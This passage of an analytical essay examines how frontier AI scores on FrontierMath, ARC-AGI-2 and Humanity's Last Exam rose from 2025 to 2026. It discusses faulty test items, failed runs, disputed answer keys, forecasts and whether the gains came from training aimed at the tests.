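A larger test reduces this noise. With 2,500 questions, as on Humanity's Last Exam, scores of 0.7% and 1.8% would mean about 17 and 45 correct answers, a difference too large to be sampling error. A large enough test can therefore detect progress even when scores are near zero, unless lucky guesses obscure the difference, as they could on Humanity's Last Exam.

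### What happened when GPT-5 tried each problem 32 times

Another way to find ability that a low score hides is to give a model many attempts at each problem. This works only when the answers are hard to guess. On a question with five options, 32 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer. On FrontierMath, where guessing rarely works, one success in 32 attempts means that the model can sometimes solve the problem.

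Epoch AI tried this in October 2025 by running GPT-5 on all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. It ran the whole set 32 times, with ten times the usual token budget. A software bug made the runs use the model's medium reasoning setting instead of the intended high one, but Epoch AI doubted that this changed the overall result.

Some earlier evidence suggested that pass@N rises by the same amount each time N, the number of attempts, doubles. If that were always true, a model with enough attempts would eventually solve everything. GPT-5's gains shrank instead:

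| Attempts at each problem | Solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each gain was about one point smaller than the one before. If the pattern continued, going from 32 to 64 attempts would add only about half a point, and further attempts would add almost nothing. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would probably level off below 50%, though it couldn't rule out very slow growth that never stopped.

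Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but GPT-5 solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 could solve many more problems with a few more tries, but it doesn't prove that these ten were beyond it. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. Epoch AI would still count such a problem as within reach, even though 132 attempts in total would have only about a 12% chance of including a success.

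Epoch AI then added 95 existing runs from other models, including ChatGPT Agent, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Across all 127 runs, models solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. They mostly solved the same ones. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that no other model had, probably because it was the only one of these models that could search the web.

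Epoch AI estimated that more attempts could take the models of the day to 70% at most. It started from the 57%, added seven points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and then added six points, largely a guess, for all the other models. It assumed that none of these gains would overlap, so the estimate was, if anything, generous.

One reason to think models would soon master FrontierMath is that, across all runs, they had already solved almost twice as many problems as the best single run did. GPT-5 solved 134 problems at least once but only about 85 in a typical run, so part of its low score came from unreliability. Training that made models more consistent could raise scores a lot, even if they never learned to solve a new problem.

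A skeptic could point instead to the 125 problems that no model had solved in any run. Models from different companies failed on much the same problems, and extra attempts solved fewer and fewer of those that remained. On this evidence, running the same models more often would not have solved every problem.

Both readings correctly describe October 2025, but neither shows how fast models were improving. Epoch AI suggested watching which problems later gains came from. Gains only on the 165 problems already solved would mean that newer models had become more reliable, while starting to solve the other 125 would be a meaningful advance in what they could do.

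Some of those 125 problems may have been unsolvable because of mistakes in the test. Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of problems, which left about 20% that were probably too hard for the models. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five more, so its 10% allowance was probably too low.

### What a stall would have looked like

Better evidence of a stall would have been level scores from successive frontier models on the same test under the same conditions. The scores would have to be well above zero and well below 100%, so that an improvement could show, and stay level for long enough that neither chance nor the timing of releases could explain it.

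Comparing scores from tests run under different conditions can hide progress. In Epoch AI's own tests on FrontierMath, the score rose by about 17 points in four months, from about 10% for the released o3 in April to 27% for GPT-5 at its high setting. OpenAI had claimed more than 25% for its pre-release o3, and comparing GPT-5 with that figure would suggest that almost nothing had changed. But OpenAI ran that test itself, and Epoch AI notes that it may have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different set of problems (an earlier version had 180, compared with 290 in Epoch AI's test).

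Scores on ARC-AGI-1 were also well above zero in 2025. o3-mini, released in January, scored 34.5% at its high setting, and o3 reached 53% in April. Epoch AI lists o3-pro at 59% in June, Grok 4 at 67% in July and GPT-5 at 66% in August. GPT-5 didn't improve on Grok 4, but one month without a record doesn't show a plateau on this test or on ARC-AGI-2.

The December 2024 preview of o3 had already scored higher than any of these, so someone who included it could say that the record had not risen for eight months. But OpenAI never released that version, and its runs were so expensive that the comparison would reflect a very large difference in spending as well as a difference in models.

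The flattest scores were on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85% in June, Grok 4 87% in July and GPT-5 86% in August. These scores meet some of the conditions for a stall, but they cover only about two months, and each has a standard error of about 2.5 points. They were also nearing the ceiling. Epoch AI lists o1-mini at 60% in September 2024, so scores had risen quickly before they levelled off.

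To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the same logistic curve as above, but adds a slope for each benchmark that sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Not every model has to take every test. If an old model and a newer one share an easy test, and the newer one shares a hard test with the latest model, all three can go on the same scale. The position of a model at the floor on one test can therefore depend mainly on its scores on other tests, and Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

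On this index, Epoch AI scores o1, released in December 2024, at 142.7. The best score then rose to 144.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, 147.1 with o3 in April, 147.5 with o3-pro in June and 150 with GPT-5 in August. Neighbouring models' scores are often too close to tell apart, but the 90% intervals for o1 and o3 don't overlap, so the rise from o1 to o3 is unlikely to be noise.

From o1 to GPT-5, the index rose about 11 points a year. That is a little slower than the 14 points a year Epoch AI finds for reasoning models since September 2024, but nearly twice the 6 points a year it finds for models without reasoning. Ho and colleagues also found that a straight line fitted to the frontier up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models.

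Between April and July, the best score on the index rose by less than half a point, and Grok 4, at 146.9, scored slightly below o3. Those months alone gave some reason to suspect a slowdown, but three months is short compared with the usual gaps between major models, and GPT-5 then raised the best score by 2.5 points.

In a single index, gains in one kind of work can also hide a stall in another. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers. The fourth, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed steady progress but no acceleration. The scores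 from January to August 2025 are therefore good evidence against a general stall, but much weaker evidence about work that is hard to mark automatically.

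## How much of the failure came from faults in the tests and the test conditions?

A model can lose marks without getting anything wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts re-marked models' answers on physics benchmarks, sorts apparent mistakes into three kinds. In a model error, the question and answer key are sound and the model's answer is wrong. In a grader error, the marking program rejects a correct answer, often because it is in a different but equivalent form. In a benchmark error, the question or the answer key is faulty. A model can also run out of tokens or lose its connection before it answers. All four problems have occurred on FrontierMath.

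### FrontierMath's faulty problems

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had a serious fault, such as an ambiguous statement, a wrong answer or a bug in the checking script. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The marking program for one had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of its successor, GPT-5.2, so Epoch AI re-marked the saved answers. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch AI fixed the wording and gave it again to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Two of them solved it. Each of the 48 problems in Tier 4 is worth about two percentage points. GPT-5 Pro had set its record in October by a single problem, so one such fault could have changed which model came first.

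Most of the errors came to light that spring. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. It believed most of the flags were right, but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. It released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes, which affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%:

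| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the update | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share affected | 43% | 38% |
| Highest possible score if no faulty problem could earn a mark | 57% | 62% |

The last row is a worst case in which none of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems could earn a mark, so a perfect solver would have scored 31 out of 50, or 62%. The best score when Tier 4 came out was o4-mini's 6.25%. On that assumption, o4-mini would have solved roughly 10% of the sound problems (6.25% divided by 62%). It failed 45 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI scored, and at most 19 of those failures can have come from faulty problems, so at least 26 were on sound ones.

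The same calculation for Tiers 1 to 3 raises any score by a factor of at most about 1.75. The models tested at launch scored under 2% and would still have scored under 4%, so errors can't explain why scores started near zero. GPT-5's 29% in October 2025 could become about 50%, so errors may explain a good deal of why it didn't score higher.

The real effect was probably smaller, because a model can sometimes get credit for a faulty problem, for example by guessing what an ambiguous question meant. The October 2025 count suggests that this happened. By then, models had solved 165 of the 290 scored problems at least once. If every faulty problem had been impossible, models could have solved only 162 to 172 (the range depends on how many of the ten public samples were faulty). In that case, the models of 2025 would already have solved nearly every sound problem, which is hard to believe. Even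 so, many of the 125 unsolved problems were probably faulty, so they are weaker evidence of the models' limits than they seemed at the time.

The best check is to run a 2025 model on the corrected problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose after the corrections while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. GPT-5 scored 22% on the corrected Tier 4, or nine of 41 problems. The 32 problems it failed had been through a full review, so faulty questions can't account for many of those failures.

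### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse had its own literature-search agent, Crow, and independent experts check the official answers to the 321 questions without images against published research. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

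The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* puts the number of affected questions at roughly 93. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

Ríos blames the way the organisers chose questions. Adversarial filtering does concentrate errors. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong answer in the key. Current models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, so the organisers remove 760 and keep 190. A model that gives the true answer to one of the other 50 is marked wrong, so all 50 stay in. The share of questions with a wrong answer in the key rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers then have to find these errors, but the exam's reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes.

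Phan and colleagues answered the criticism in a later version of their preprint. Experts from leading American research universities had audited two samples of 200 questions for them, and each question's writer could respond to objections. The first audit showed which kinds of question tended to be imprecise, such as those that relied on rounded numbers, and the organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam. In the second audit, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the answers.

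They also ran a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, where the disagreement rate was about 18%. If they counted a question as disputed whenever a single reviewer objected, the rate rose to 25%. They consider that rule close to FutureHouse's method, and they give three reasons for not trusting it:

- One reviewer sometimes knew of a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.
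- Some answers come from a contributor's own experiments, so a search of the literature can't confirm them.
- Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, which needn't be a perfect answer.

The first point is a good reason to use several reviewers. The second is less convincing as a reply to FutureHouse, whose 29% covers answers that published work contradicts, not ones that nobody has published. It is also hard to reconcile with the organisers' aim of using only answers that experts would agree on. Both sides had a stake in the result, since the organisers were defending their own exam and FutureHouse was using its own software. Even if the organisers' lower estimate is right, experts would dispute about 385 of the 2,500 answers.

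Errors in the answer key explain little of the low scores. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong and models never match them, the highest possible score is about 85%, and excluding those questions raises GPT-5's score from 25.3% to 30%. If FutureHouse's 29% error rate applied to the whole exam, GPT-5 would get 36%, and GPT-4o would go from 2.7% to 3.8%. The 29% rate is probably too high for the whole exam, because FutureHouse checked only chemistry and biology and the largest subject is mathematics. The errors will matter much more once models score 70% or 80%, because the only questions a model still misses may be those with wrong official answers.

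Others have since tried to correct the exam. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), experts checked each question's wording, answer and explanation. They accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that both the problem and the final answer were correct, and they revised others. Phan and colleagues also planned a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

When several strong models all failed a question, the *HLE-Verified* team could send it back to experts. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) similarly re-checked every question written at a workshop that no model had solved. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but only those that lower models' scores. If the answer key contains a mistake that models also tend to make, their wrong answers are marked correct and nobody is prompted to check the question. Corrections made this way will therefore tend to raise scores.

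### Runs that broke down

Epoch AI originally limited each model to 100,000 tokens per FrontierMath problem. GPT-5, at its medium setting, scored 25% on Tiers 1 to 3 and went over the limit on 3% of the problems. With a limit ten times as high, it scored 29% and never reached the limit. Epoch AI made the higher limit standard on 13 November 2025 because models were exceeding the old one more and more often.

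The extra tokens may not account for all four points. Three per cent of 290 problems is about nine, and solving all nine would have added only three points. Chance could easily explain the rest. GPT-5 may also have worked differently on other problems, because Epoch AI tells the model in its instructions how many tokens it has.

Network errors and timeouts affected other runs. The table below shows how much difference they could have made. The fourth column assumes the model would have solved the lost problems at the same rate as the other problems, and the last column assumes it would have solved them all.

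| Run | Recorded score | Problems lost | Score at the same success rate | Score if all were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium), FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 | 25% | 3% | 26% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 | 10% | 21 of 290 | 11% | 17% |
| Grok 4, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 2% | 8 of 48 | 2.5% | 19% |
| o3 (medium), ARC-AGI-1 | 53% | 7 of 100 | 57% | 60% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI retried each failed problem at least ten times before marking it wrong, and the failures did not recur in a later run. For Grok 4, Epoch AI was in a hurry to publish, so it scored all eight affected Tier 4 problems without retrying them. Grok 4 solved one Tier 4 problem in total. To match o4-mini's three, it would have needed to solve two of those eight, a far higher rate than it managed on the other 40.

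When ARC Prize ran o3 at its high setting on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025, the model returned answers to only 15 of the 120 tasks and got about one right. At its high setting, o4-mini returned answers to 11 and got two right.

The high-setting runs could not be scored fairly. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 (high) returned answers for 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong lowers its score to about 30%, well below the 53% it got at the medium setting. ARC Prize found that earlier answers were more often correct and that weaker settings also tended to fail the unanswered tasks. The unanswered tasks were therefore harder than average, so leaving them out makes the score too high. ARC Prize left both high-setting runs off its leaderboard.

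In the complete ARC-AGI-2 results, available by June, o3 (high) scored 6.5% and o4-mini (high) scored 6.1%. Both scores were more than twice the medium-setting scores that people had been quoting since April. The timeouts had made the models look weaker than they were, but only by a few percentage points.

### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10%

The biggest gap between two published scores was for o3 on FrontierMath. When OpenAI previewed the model in December 2024, it claimed that o3 could solve over 25% of the problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version, which scored about 10%. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) is one of several news reports on the difference.

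One likely reason is that the public o3 was a different model from the preview and had less computing power. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had also fine-tuned the public version for chat and other products. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time" computing settings, meaning that the model did a lot of computation on each problem.

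Epoch AI also suggested a more powerful harness or a different set of problems as possible explanations, but the problems can't be the whole explanation. o3 solved about 10% of Epoch AI's 290 problems, or 29. Even if the 290 included all 180 problems from the earlier version, and all 29 that o3 solved were among those 180, it would have scored only 16% on the earlier version.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the model, the computing power and the harness each contributed. The ARC-AGI-1 results make the general explanation believable, because ARC Prize ran both versions itself and the preview did far better. But the 25% on FrontierMath is OpenAI's own figure, from a test that Epoch AI did not help run, on problems that OpenAI had paid for and could mostly see.

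The two scores also measure different things. Epoch AI's 10% is the better guide to what a customer could get from o3 in April 2025. If OpenAI's figure is sound, the company already had a system four months earlier that could do more than twice as well, though it wasn't willing to offer the public anything that expensive to run. In that case, the 10% understates how far AI had advanced, but even the higher figure leaves about three-quarters of the problems unsolved.

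## What happened to the scores after August 2025?

Scores on all three tests rose sharply in the year after GPT-5's release. GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, 22% on the corrected version of FrontierMath's Tier 4 and 25.3% on Humanity's Last Exam. By September 2026, the best reported scores were 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, 97.6% on Tier 4 and 61.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, although the 61.4% covers only the exam's text questions.

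### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize's 2025 contest ran from 26 March to 3 November on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. In total, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, which had to run within the contest's computing limits. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private puzzles, and the runner-up scored 16.53%.

NVARC trained its system on artificial puzzles, and the system then trained again briefly on the examples in each test puzzle. It also used parts of the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only about 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that revises its answer up to 16 times. On its own, the network scored about 8%, according to its author, close to the 8.6% that Claude Opus 4 had scored in June.

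AI companies' models scored higher, usually at a higher cost. In the table, the figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are OpenAI's own, as listed in *GPT-5.2 · ARC-AGI-2* by the software firm IntuitionLabs. The others come from ARC Prize, which tests companies' models on the semi-private puzzles.

| 2025 | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| November | NVARC (private puzzles) | 24.03% | $0.20 |
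| By December | GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | – |
| By 5 December | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| By 5 December | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| By 5 December | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | about $30 |
| December | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.9% | – |
| December | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | – |

IntuitionLabs also lists 27.64% for NVARC, citing NVIDIA, but the contest's official score was 24.03%.

Poetiq, a startup, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 by 23 points without changing the model. It used what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and uses the result to improve the next attempt. The method suits ARC-AGI-2 because every puzzle comes with solved examples, so a program can test a proposed rule on them before it submits an answer. The extra attempts raised the cost per solved task from about $2.60 to about $57.

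ARC Prize expected AI companies to build such loops into their own products. GPT-5.2 reached about the same score later that month, so if OpenAI's figures are right, an outside harness was no longer needed to get past 50%.

Scores kept rising in 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February, and the best reported score rose to 92.5% in July and 95.0% in September. OpenAI reported the September score itself. ARC Prize's human panel had averaged 60%, so by February the best model was well ahead of the average person on these puzzles.

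### FrontierMath

Epoch AI ran most of the Tier 4 tests below. Version 1 had 48 scored problems. Version 2, which Epoch AI released in June 2026 to correct the errors it had found, has 41.

The results for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Both June results come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The score for Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that coordinates AI agents on a problem, comes from a less reliable source, AgentWiki's *Frontier Math*. The last figure comes from henry's (2026) Chinese news report, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

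| Date | System | Version | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% | Epoch AI, on the ChatGPT website and again with its own harness |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 19% | Epoch AI's harness |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 31% | Epoch AI, by hand on the ChatGPT website |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% | Epoch AI, before the model's release |
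| First half of 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 1 | 48% | Secondary report |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 | about 75% | Epoch AI's harness |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 88% | Epoch AI's harness |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97.6% | Press report |

Chance could explain some of the individual increases, such as the one from nine correct answers to 15 in January. It is unlikely to explain the whole rise on version 1, where GPT-5 Pro solved six problems and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, a difference of about three standard errors.

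The models were becoming more reliable and solving new problems. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, models had collectively solved 13 of the 48 problems at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 in a single run, plus four that no model had solved before. By March, the number of problems solved at least once had reached 20.

Some of the new solutions weren't what the problems' authors had intended. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Another mathematician, whose problem was still unsolved in January, thought that models failed it because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. When he had needed to prove it in his own research, he had found that the truth was subtler.

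The jump in June is partly due to the new version of the test. NewsInfo's *ИИ решает задачи, на которые учёные тратят месяцы* (2025) reports that GPT-5, at its high setting, had solved four of the 48 problems, or 8%, by October 2025. GPT-5 scored 22% on version 2. Epoch AI had also raised the token budget tenfold between the two scores, and four correct answers is a small number, so the corrections may not account for the whole difference. Still, the gap between GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% and Claude Fable 5's 88% clearly reflects both a better model and a better test.

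Comparing scores on version 2 alone avoids this problem. Those scores rose from 22% for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, to 88% for Claude Fable 5 ten months later. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving 40 of the 41 problems. henry reports that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Scores on the easier Tiers 1 to 3 rose too. Epoch AI measured 38% for Gemini 3 Pro and 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on version 1, and 87% for Claude Fable 5 on version 2.

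### Humanity's Last Exam

The exam's scores rose more slowly. The Korean newspaper article *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제* (전, 2026) reported the January results in the table, which come from the Center for AI Safety. The February score is from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

| 2026 | Model | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | Full exam |
| January | GPT-5.2 | 29.9% | Full exam |
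| January | Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.8% | Full exam |
| January | DeepSeek 3.2 | 21.8% | Full exam |
| February | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | Full exam |
| September | Best reported score | 61.4% | Text only |

The table leaves out scores from models that used tools such as web search, because tools can greatly affect results on an exam of specialist knowledge. GPT-5's reported 42% from August 2025 was probably achieved with tools, so it can't be compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 38.3%.

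The text questions make up 86% of the exam, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). A model that scored 61.4% on them would score about 53% on the full exam if it got every image question wrong, and about 67% if it got them all right. The best model had therefore passed 50% on the full exam by September.

Unlike Tier 4, the exam could still show small improvements. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports a five-point gain between two OpenAI models released a week apart.

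### How long each test lasted

The table shows how long it took for any AI system to reach 50% and 90% on each test. The two parts of FrontierMath have separate rows because they came out eight months apart.

| Test | Launch | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | 8 months | about 16 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | at most 11 months | about 14 months |
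| FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 | November 2024 | 16 months | 87% after 19 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam (without tools) | 23 January 2025 | 13 to 20 months | not reached after 20 months |

For Tier 4, both times depend on version 2. GPT-5.5 is the earliest model in the Tier 4 table to pass 50%, and it was available by 1 May 2026, when ARC Prize published an analysis of it. GPT-5.4 Pro might have passed 50% in March if Epoch AI had corrected the problems by then. Its 18 correct answers would be 44% of 41 problems, assuming all 18 stayed in the test, so it would have needed three more to pass 50%.

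These times partly reflect when each test came out. Tiers 1 to 3 are easier than Tier 4, but the best scores on them took longer to reach 50% because models were much weaker when they came out in November 2024 than when Tier 4 did in July 2025. The best scores on all these tests passed 50% within a period of about nine months, between December 2025 and September 2026.

### Why Humanity's Last Exam rose more slowly

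Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam in the same month, so the slower rise in exam scores must be largely due to the exam itself. One explanation is that many of its questions depend on obscure facts. A model that hasn't learned how many tendons a hummingbird's tail bone supports can't work it out by reasoning for longer, and it can't check a guess. In contrast, a model can test a rule against the solved examples on ARC-AGI-2, and it can often run a program to check small cases on FrontierMath.

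In December 2025, ARC Prize made a broader point that supports this explanation. It wrote that reasoning systems could reliably handle a field if the underlying model knew enough about it and the task gave feedback that a program could verify. For many of the exam's questions, neither condition holds.

But obscure facts can't explain everything, because 41% of the exam is mathematics. A hypothetical model that answered 90% of the mathematics questions correctly would need only about 42% on everything else to score 61.4% overall. A middling total is therefore compatible with very strong mathematics and patchy knowledge of other subjects. Separate scores for reasoning and knowledge questions would be the best evidence, and a new version of the exam makes this comparison possible. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, half reasoning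 and half knowledge, that has replaced the full exam in the company's index.

The other explanation is faulty answer keys, and audits of the exam provide direct evidence of them. Based on the organisers' own estimate of disputed answers, the highest possible score may be only about 85%, in which case even a perfect candidate could not reach the 90% mark.

Obscure facts probably explain more of the slow rise to 50% than wrong answers in the key do, though wrong answers matter more as scores approach 85%. Leaving out the disputed questions would raise Gemini 3 Pro's score from 38.3% to about 45%, and Gemini 3 Deep Think's from 48.4% to about 57%. The best score would then have passed 50% by February 2026, which is still slower than on ARC-AGI-2.

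Some questions have both problems. Live Science quotes one that asks for Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology. Ancient writers disagree about who Jason's mother was, so a model could know the myths well and still not give the answer in the key. Comparing wrong answers across models could help separate the two causes. If several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, the key may be wrong, but if their answers all differ, they are probably guessing.

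### How the forecasts turned out

People tended to expect too much progress on Humanity's Last Exam and too little on FrontierMath. Phan and colleagues had written that models could plausibly exceed 50% on the exam by the end of 2025. The best score in the Center for AI Safety's January results was about 12 points below that, and Gemini 3 Deep Think still fell just short in February. Phan and colleagues weren't badly wrong, since they had said only that it was plausible. The commentator in Fortune who thought the exam could be saturated within 12 months was much further off.

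Epoch AI projected that a model would reach 70% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 in the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June, well above the projection. However, Epoch AI made the projection when the test still contained many faulty problems, and on that version GPT-5.4 Pro had reached only 50% by March.

Epoch AI estimated that the models of 2025 could solve at most 70% of these problems, even with many more attempts. A higher score from a 2026 model doesn't refute that estimate, because it was only about the 2025 models. Later results fit the idea that scores could rise a lot if models solved problems more reliably. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that ChatGPT Agent solved 49% of the problems at least once in 16 runs. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 50% in a single run.

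Manifold traders bet on the best Tier 4 score by the end of 2025. They thought a score between 10% and 20% was most likely, giving it a 50% chance in late October and 61% in mid-December. Gemini 3 Pro's 19% fell in that range. It had solved nine problems, and a tenth would have raised its score to 21%. Three other problems failed because of connection errors, and Epoch AI marked them as wrong.

The timing of one test also helped the traders. GPT-5.2 Pro came out in December, but Epoch AI's automated runs kept timing out. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that Epoch AI got the model's score of 31% only in January, when it ran the test by hand. If the automated runs had worked, the best score of 2025 could have been well above the traders' favoured range.

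Manifold's traders were more cautious about the longer term. In October 2025, they gave a 63% chance that an AI would score 95% or more on FrontierMath before 2030. GPT-6 Astra passed that level on Tier 4 less than a year later.

Several mathematicians had expected AI to take much longer to solve the problems. Tao had predicted that they would remain unsolved by AI for several years, apparently referring to Tier 3. In June 2026, 19 months after FrontierMath's launch, Claude Fable 5 failed only about 37 of the 285 scored problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so it failed at most about 37 in Tier 3.

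Pak had thought that AI would solve some problems within five to ten years and might not solve others for 50. If he meant Tier 4, he was far too cautious, since AI had solved all of its problems about 14 months after the tier came out, not counting seven that Epoch AI removed. Borcherds and Tao had also forecast when AI would do research by itself, but scores on problems with known answers can't test those forecasts.

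## Did the later gains show broader ability or training aimed at the tests?

AI developers can raise a model's benchmark scores without improving its general ability much. Similarly, a student who works through hundreds of past papers will usually do better in the exam without learning much more of the subject. Once a benchmark is famous, developers can train models on huge numbers of similar tasks, build a harness that suits its format and spend more money on each question, all without breaking any rules. If this explains why scores rose so fast after August 2025, a skeptic could accept the scores and still argue that general ability had barely changed.

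### Practice on ARC-style puzzles

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the successor to its ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 benchmarks, describes how a developer could prepare a model for puzzles it has never seen. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, checks the answers with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. If the private puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, the model will have practised something close to most of them. ARC Prize believes this has happened with both earlier benchmarks, "either incidentally or intentionally".

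Its main example is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that includes "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC puzzles use for those digits. ARC Prize's prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or give the colour code, so the model had almost certainly learned the code in training. This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but not that Google generated puzzles to raise its score, because the public tasks had been online for years.

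The 2025 contest offers clearer evidence that practice helps. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, report that the winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Across the 82 approaches they surveyed, each type of system typically scored one-third to one-half as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, so much of the skill didn't carry over even to puzzles in the same format. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had nearly closed that gap, scoring over 96% on the old test and 84.6% on the new one. Either better reasoning or practice on the newer kind of puzzle could explain this, and Vahdati and colleagues say they can't determine which explains the higher scores of larger models.

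Harnesses built for the test also raised scores. Poetiq, the startup whose software had added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score, reported 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), an observer objected that this software might not work on real tasks. Poetiq replied that the puzzle solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was meant for general use. Poetiq also noted that many models did significantly worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones, the usual sign that models have seen the public tasks before.

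Higher spending explains less of the rise. Vahdati and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $1.88 per task. The cheaper run of the o3 preview scored lower and had an estimated cost per task about 100 times as high.

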